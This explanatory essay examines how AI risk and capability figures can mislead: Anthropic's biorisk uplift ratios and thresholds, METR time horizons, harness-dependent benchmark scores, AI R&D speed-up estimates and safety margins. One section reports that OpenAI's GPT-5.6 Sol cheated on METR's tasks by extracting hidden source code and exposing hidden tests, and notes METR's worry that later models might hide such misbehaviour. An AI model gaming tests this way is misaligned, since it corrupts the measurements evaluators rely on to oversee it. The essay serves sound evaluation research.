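Dividing the rounded scores gives 2.52 for Opus 4, so Anthropic presumably used the unrounded scores. Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

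Every participant also made critical failures, errors serious enough to defeat a plan. The 2.53 is therefore a ratio of partial-credit scores. If Deloitte had counted only plans without a critical failure, every group would have scored zero and the ratio would have been undefined.

### A threshold beyond the top of the scale

A month later, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned the upper threshold in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. The control group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold ratio of 5 would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had not stated the range of scores, and Ho and Berg added that the threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100%.

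On any scale that stops at 100%, the highest possible ratio is 100% divided by the baseline:

| Control group's score | Highest possible ratio | Ratio if the model group scores 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The same 63% could give a ratio far above the upper threshold or far below the lower one, depending on the control group's score. A ratio of 5 is possible only if the control group scores 20% or less, and a ratio of 2.8 only if it scores less than about 36%. A company could make its model look safer by recruiting more skilled participants or giving them better search tools.

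The thresholds' origin probably explains the 125%. Anthropic first published them in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and said they came from an analysis of uplift in a "real-world" trial. If an unaided beginner has a 1% chance of succeeding at a difficult project, a fivefold increase would raise the chance to 5%, far below the maximum of 100%. Anthropic then applied similar thresholds to scores for written plans, which started at 25%.

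Anthropic considered this cautious because a written test leaves out obstacles such as hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. A model that greatly improves a plan may help much less in carrying it out. But the ceiling limits the ratio that a written test can show, so the test could also understate uplift. It is also unclear how marks relate to the chance of success. For example, if a project had three independent steps, raising each step's chance of success from 25% to 63% would make overall success about 16 times as likely.

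Anthropic also expressed the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it did not define. Ho and Berg suggested that this might mean the gain divided by the model group's score. That equals 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the ratio, and it is exactly 0.8 when *r* is 5. Their guess is therefore probably right, in which case the second form has the same problem as the first. If "raw uplift" instead meant a gain of 80 percentage points, the model group would need to score 105%.

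For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also set a threshold that a model could reach. An average score of 80% in the model group would indicate ASL-3 capability, while an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. With a baseline of 25%, a score of 80% gives an uplift ratio of 3.2.

### One result in three forms

Opus 4 users scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group. The control group was 75 points short of a perfect score, so the model closed about half of that gap. The share of the gap closed is (*m* − *c*) / (100% − *c*), where *m* is the model group's score and *c* is the control group's.

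The table gives the ratio, the points gained and the share of the gap closed for both models and both thresholds, assuming a maximum score of 100%.

| | Score | Ratio | Points gained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 | 17 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 | 38 | 51% |
| Lower threshold | 70% | 2.8 | 45 | 60% |
| Perfect plans | 100% | 4 | 75 | 100% |
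| Upper threshold | 125% | 5 | 100 | 133% |

The last column shows that Opus 4 was halfway to perfect plans, and that the danger level lay beyond even a perfect plan. Someone who compares 2.5 with 5 may instead think that Opus 4 was only halfway to the danger level. The lower threshold also looks closer as a score, since the model group needed only seven more points to reach it.

Which of these measures is best depends on the purpose. The ratio suits a rare event whose probability could rise a lot, such as success in the real world, while the share of the gap closed suits a test on which the control group already does fairly well. If two models' trials had different baselines, the choice of measure can also change which model appears to help more.

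### How uncertain the ratio was

Anthropic reported a spread for each average but no uncertainty interval for the ratio. An approximate interval follows from the averages, the spreads and the group sizes. Because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way, statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, which behaves more like a bell curve. If a group has *n* people, an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the model and control groups, then

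variance of ln(ratio) ≈ *s*₁² / (*n*₁*m*₁²) + *s*₀² / (*n*₀*m*₀²)

If each group had nine people who worked and were marked independently, and "±" means one standard deviation, the variance of the log ratio is 0.0348, with 0.0047 from the model group and 0.0300 from the control group. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.186. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of ln(2.53), which converts back to a ratio of about 1.8 to 3.6. Allowing for the small samples widens the interval slightly, to between 1.7 and 3.8.

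Anthropic did not define "±" where it reported the scores, and other meanings give wider intervals:

| Meaning of "±" | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| One standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 |

The last meaning is unlikely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39 points, which would require most participants to score close to either 0 or 100. The second meaning is plausible, although its interval extends past the ceiling of 4 because the formula doesn't account for that limit.

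Every version of the interval includes the 2.8 threshold. If we treat the intervals as probability distributions, the chance that the true ratio is above 2.8 is about 30% with the first interval and about 36% with the second. Anthropic's statement that the result was too close to rule out the risk is therefore statistically sound, even though the measured ratio fell below the threshold.

For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives an interval of 1.2 to 2.5 if "±" means a standard deviation, and that whole interval is below 2.8. With the second meaning, the upper end is 3.0, slightly above 2.8. The trial therefore gave Anthropic more reason to rule out the risk for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4.

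The control group accounts for 86% of the variance in the Opus 4 ratio, because its spread is large compared with its low average. If Anthropic had quadrupled the control group to 36 people, the interval would have narrowed to about 2.0 to 3.1. Quadrupling the model group instead would have barely changed it. A company that wants a more precise ratio should therefore recruit more people to work without the model.

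More participants would not remove the uncertainty about marking. Anthropic first reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but under Deloitte's updated rubric it was 1.53, more than a quarter lower. Opus 4's ratio needed to rise by only about a tenth to reach 2.8. If the old rubric had raised it in the same proportion as Sonnet's, it would have been about 3.5.

### What the ratio contributed to the decision

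Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. It said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, but could not clearly rule this out. The stronger safeguards were therefore a precaution, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on whoever wanted weaker safeguards, so uncertainty led to more protection. On the eve of the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, and uncertainty counted against them.

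Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, on which a low enough score shows that a model is below a capability threshold, from rule-in tests, which show that a model has crossed one. The uplift trial had a threshold ratio for each purpose, and ruling the risk in required a ratio of 5. But if scores could not exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio with a 25% baseline was 4, so the trial could have ruled the risk out but not in.

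The ratio probably did not cause the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would have stronger protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready and to start improving the safeguards early. The ratio of 2.53 was also in the acceptable range, so a strict reading of the thresholds would have led to the opposite conclusion.

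Other evidence supported caution. Outside specialists who probed Opus 4 found that it substantially increased risk in some areas, and several thought it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. It also did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some automated tests. Judging by the order of events, Anthropic would probably have applied the same safeguards if the ratio had been 2.0 or 3.5.

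The ratio was more useful for comparing models. On the updated rubric, it was 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, which supported treating Opus 4 differently. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published in September, described the trial without giving the ratio in its text. It reported that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, got much higher scores and made substantially fewer critical failures.

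Ho and Berg objected to the threshold but considered the precautionary decision largely justified. They thought the tests AI companies were using gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. However, the tests were also too limited to rule this out.

The 125% problem was visible only because Anthropic had published both a baseline and a threshold. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for their individual tests. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. But Anthropic did not publish the rubric, so outsiders could not judge what a score of 63% meant.

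### A laboratory trial with a different answer

A written plan may help little if its author cannot carry it out. Anthropic saw no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot, but the pilot had only eight participants, and even those without the model did surprisingly well. An uplift ratio cannot rise much above 1 when the control group nearly always succeeds.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. This was apparently the laboratory study that Anthropic had announced it was co-sponsoring with both.

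The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

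The main outcome was completing a sequence of three of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people completed the sequence, two more completions in the AI group would have given that group the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. The sequence was much harder than any of them expected, which left the trial too small. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

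Other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, the routine growing of cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratio was only 1.25, but it could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

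After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. The model let the effect of AI differ between tasks but used the results of each to improve the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 86% chance that AI helped at all.

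The two trials are compatible. Deloitte gave partial credit for written plans, while the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only finished work. The step-by-step results suggest that some of the difference between 2.53 and 0.79 came from this scoring, since the AI group looked better once researchers counted partial progress. Practical tasks also require skills that are hard to learn from text, and both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

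### How each figure would brief a board

An executive could choose a single true figure from either trial and give a board almost any impression:

| One-line briefing | Likely impression | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| "People scored 2.5 times as high with our model" | The model is dangerous | Everyone made critical failures, and the plans were never put into practice |
| "The ratio was below our threshold of 2.8" | The model is safe | The interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 |
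| "5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without" | AI does not help | Only nine people succeeded |
| "AI makes success 1.4 times as likely" | AI gives a modest but definite benefit | The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit at all |

Directors might react more strongly to "2.5 times" than to "38 points", like the health authority members who favoured relative risk reductions. But supplying the baseline would not be enough for the laboratory result, because "5.2% against 6.6%" already includes it and still misleads by omitting how few people the percentages represent.

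A slightly longer briefing could prevent most of these misreadings. For the written trial, a board could hear that people averaged 25% with the internet and 63% with Opus 4, that all of them made critical failures, and that the trial was too small to show whether the ratio was above 2.8. For the laboratory trial, the board could hear that four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, and that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

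The board would also need to know how old the result was. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. When they published in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old.

### Newer trials and changing baselines

Anthropic has continued to run uplift trials, including two for a model it released in February 2026 and two for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April. An unofficial summary, *Section 2*, reports that average scores in one of the Mythos Preview trials ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68, a ratio of about 2.5.

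A trial for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, shows how a changing baseline can hide a model's progress. Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a difficult technical protocol, and said in advance that an uplift ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability. The ratio was 1.97, compared with 1.82 for Opus 4 in an earlier trial of the same kind.

The participants in the later trial had four days instead of two, which raised the control group's average. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group. Dividing each model's score by its ratio gives the approximate baselines:

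| Model | Time allowed | Control group | With the model | Ratio | Points gained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 27% | 50% | 1.82 | 22 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 34% | 67% | 1.97 | 33 | 50% |

The ratio rose by only 8% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the number of points gained rose by almost half. The extra time may account for some of that increase, because people with the model also had longer to use it. If the control group in the later trial had scored about half a point lower on average, the ratio would have reached 2. Unless the groups were far larger than those in the May 2025 trial, chance could easily have moved the average by that much.

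## Time horizons, test scores and research speed-ups as headline figures for AI

An uplift ratio depends on how well people perform without the model, so a change in the control group can hide a change in the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. In March 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and, from the same test results, about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

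### From task times to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task, an average that suits times differing by multiples. Where it has no reliable human time for a task, it often uses an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

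Next, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians also used for the shuttle's O-ring damage. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* the model's chance of success, the formula that METR (2026) gave in March amounts to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The test results determine *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one-half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate:

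*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The two horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a shallow slope, with β at about 0.6. The table extends the same curve to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 19 seconds |

METR publishes only 50% and 80% horizons. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would fail to reach 99%.

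The success rate that matters depends on the use. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a high rate. Someone who can check the results and try again may accept 50%, but retrying helps less than that figure suggests. On tasks of roughly two hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

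The 50% and 80% horizons also come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR showed the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks over 30 hours, so it has little data to correct the curve at the long end.

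*How to game the METR plot* describes an underestimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% time horizon was only 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours.

Human completion times are another weak point. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The measured horizon can also depend on whether public tasks are included. When METR left them out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

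The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people. The measure applies mainly to self-contained software work. For tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

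| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Each way of handling the cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure ignores the chance that Sol could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success equates exploiting a bug with doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

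METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. An executive given one figure without the scoring rule could therefore think Sol was ordinary or extraordinary, depending on the figure.

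METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Its conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI, whose communications and legal teams also had to approve the post. METR said that their review had not changed its conclusions.

The cheating was also a safety finding, which the "11.3 hours" figure leaves out. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected it. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it.

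### The first year on the chart

METR's best-known figure is the doubling time, which is how long the horizons of the leading models take to double. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, based on an enlarged set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. The last column projects each trend forward from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes, to a month of human work (167 hours).

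| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 32 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 21 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 14 months |

The same chart gives growth of 17 times a year since 2024 but 3.6 times a year since 2019, so people can choose the figure that makes AI progress sound faster or slower. The longer period includes more models, so one unusual result has less influence on the estimate. But if growth has sped up, the longer period understates the current pace. The period since 2024 captures a recent acceleration better but covers few models, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for it.

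The estimated growth rate depends on the tasks as well as the dates. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, and with a slightly different set of models, the time horizon doubled every 109 days from 2024 onwards, which is about tenfold growth a year. METR thinks the two task sets probably differ somewhat in difficulty.

Once the period is fixed, errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors. None changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, whereas one error the size of the variation between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend.

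A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in early 2025. Some of the faster growth since 2023 may have come from the small differences in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

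METR changed its tests again in an update published on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

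In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Both measures could be accurate, since real work is less tidy than a benchmark.

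Other researchers use "time horizon" for a different measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must solve without writing out its reasoning. A reader who compared this with METR's 12 hours for the older Opus 4.6 might wrongly conclude that Astra was far weaker.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI models play unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and goals (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember.

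With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the GPT-6 Astra score to compare with other models' scores. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral and the adapter as specific to OpenAI. If each developer's model ran with its own adapter, a difference in scores could come from the model or the software around it. The software can make a large difference, since Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number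 came from a harness, not the model*.

OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses makes Astra's result look 13 times as high as Sol's. With the Standard harness for both, it is still 8 times as high.

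OpenAI had already objected that the official harness understated what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level under official conditions. If the two settings also tripled Sol's 7.8%, it would score about 23%, and Astra's 99.9% would be roughly four times as high.

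The objection has some merit, because customers can use a model with its developer's own software. A buyer comparing developers should look at the 62.7% figure, but a safety team that wants to know the most Astra can do should pay more attention to the 99.9% figure.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies. In 2026 it published several internal figures, which seem to contradict one another.

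| Anthropic's figure | What it measures | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "led" in August, under human supervision | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| 52-fold | How much faster a piece of AI training code ran after Claude optimised it | Anthropic, in a timed test |
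| No sustained doubling | Overall pace of progress | Anthropic |

All four can be true because research has many parts, and speeding up one leaves the time for the others unchanged. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to processors. The table uses the 52-fold speed-up:

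| Share of research time that becomes 52 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.96 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times |

Even if Claude made half of all research work 52 times faster, the overall pace of research would not quite double. A single task makes up much less than half of that work, so the same speed-up on one task would have a much smaller effect.

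The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to research speed-up for a similar reason. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. When code is easy to produce, engineers may also build things they would once have skipped, and these are likely to be worth less. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that even an eightfold rise in code output need not mean research is twice as fast.

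The 26% figure depends on what counts as leading a project. A researcher who supervises such a project still spends time on it. The rise from under 1% in February relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and nobody outside the company has checked those ratings.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a more direct estimate. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate doesn't show whether the pace of progress has doubled, a question that matters for Anthropic's safety policy.

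The figure changed with the choice of models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi traces it from "at least 1.5" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. It reached 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A board that saw only the first figure would have had an outdated estimate within six weeks.

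Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's main reservations. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR's broader estimate of the acceleration, which allows for more of these doubts, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

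In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

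Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made checking harder but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but added that "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

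### The case for one headline figure

Reporting one measure the same way every year lets a board notice change and makes a switch to another measure more obvious. If a developer reports every version of every measure, few directors will remember the figures, and the developer can draw attention to whichever looks best that quarter.

METR's time horizon has other advantages. It is expressed in hours of human work, which people who have never seen a benchmark can understand, and it covers models of very different ability. The 50% horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's uncertainty intervals have often been a factor of two in each direction, which is small compared with that growth. The January note, by one of the original researchers, therefore puts more weight on the long-run trend than on any particular model's horizon.

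This argument supports using the horizon to track progress over years. It is a much weaker reason to use the horizon for a decision about one new model, where a factor of two may change the outcome. According to the same note, there is little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

A memorable figure can also gain more trust than it deserves. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) observed that on some days the whole technology world seemed to be waiting for METR's next update. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased, and thinks the graph spread because it made a story many experts already believed look rigorous.

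Organisations can reduce the risk by fixing the rules before they see the result. METR already had a rule of counting cheating as failure when it tested Sol, so it could not choose the rule to suit the result. It still published the results under the other two treatments of cheating. A headline figure can also include its main conditions and stay short. An organisation could tell its board that Opus 4.6 completes about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours and about 80% of those that take 70 minutes, and that the 12-hour figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

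## Safety margins and "cannot rule out" in AI risk frameworks

A twofold error in a capability estimate matters when the model is close to a capability threshold. If the threshold is one and a half times the measured value, the model may already have crossed it, whereas the error makes no difference if the threshold is ten times the measured value. AI developers and regulators call the remaining distance a safety margin, a term they borrowed from engineers, who can usually measure both ends of that distance.

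### Test scores and buffers

Nuclear engineers consider a safety margin adequate if a deliberately pessimistic prediction stays below the regulator's limit, according to a document from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The regulator sets that limit low enough to make the chance of failure negligible. Suppose that a metal tube holding reactor fuel fails at 1,500°C and the limit is 1,200°C. If the pessimistic prediction is 1,050°C, the margin to the limit is 150 degrees and the margin to failure is 450. Engineers know the margin to failure because they can heat such tubes until they fail.

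AI developers compare a model's test score with a score they chose as a warning sign, which gives them something like the 150 degrees. They have no equivalent of the 450, because nobody knows what score on a biology test would mean a model could help someone carry out a real attack. The score is also less certain than a temperature, since the same model may do much better with other tools or more attempts.

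Even a numerical threshold can leave a margin too small to mean much. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, one threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model can cross it if progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's October estimate of a similar ratio at Anthropic was 1.9. The margin of 0.1 was far smaller than the estimate's uncertainty, so an executive who heard only that the ratio was below two would have learned very little.

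Developers also use "buffer" for the growth they allow between rounds of tests. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised new tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

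Such a buffer runs out sooner when progress is faster. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a buffer of *b* lasts ln *b* / ln *g* years. Anthropic's current policy illustrates normal progress with ninefold annual growth, and progress at double that rate with 81-fold growth.

| Increase allowed between tests | Time at 9-fold annual growth | Time at 81-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
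| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

If progress becomes twice as fast, a buffer stated in compute gives staff half as long to prepare, even though the number in the policy is the same. A limit stated in time allows more growth between tests when progress is faster. In three months, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 3 at the faster one. A developer can cap both the compute growth and the time between tests by setting both limits and testing at whichever comes first.

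### What developers have promised

| Document | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | May 2025 | May release a model under ordinary safeguards if it is "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds" |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Must judge whether risk is acceptable while "incorporating a safety margin" |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that their models will not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe |

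The EU rules come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. Its safety margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

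- the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which people might get round or switch off

The passage gives no size or unit for the margin, so two companies could both comply with very different margins. But each must describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. Those conditions may be more useful to a decision-maker than a number. For example, an executive who knows that the case for safety assumes users cannot retrain the model will recognise the danger if someone proposes letting them.

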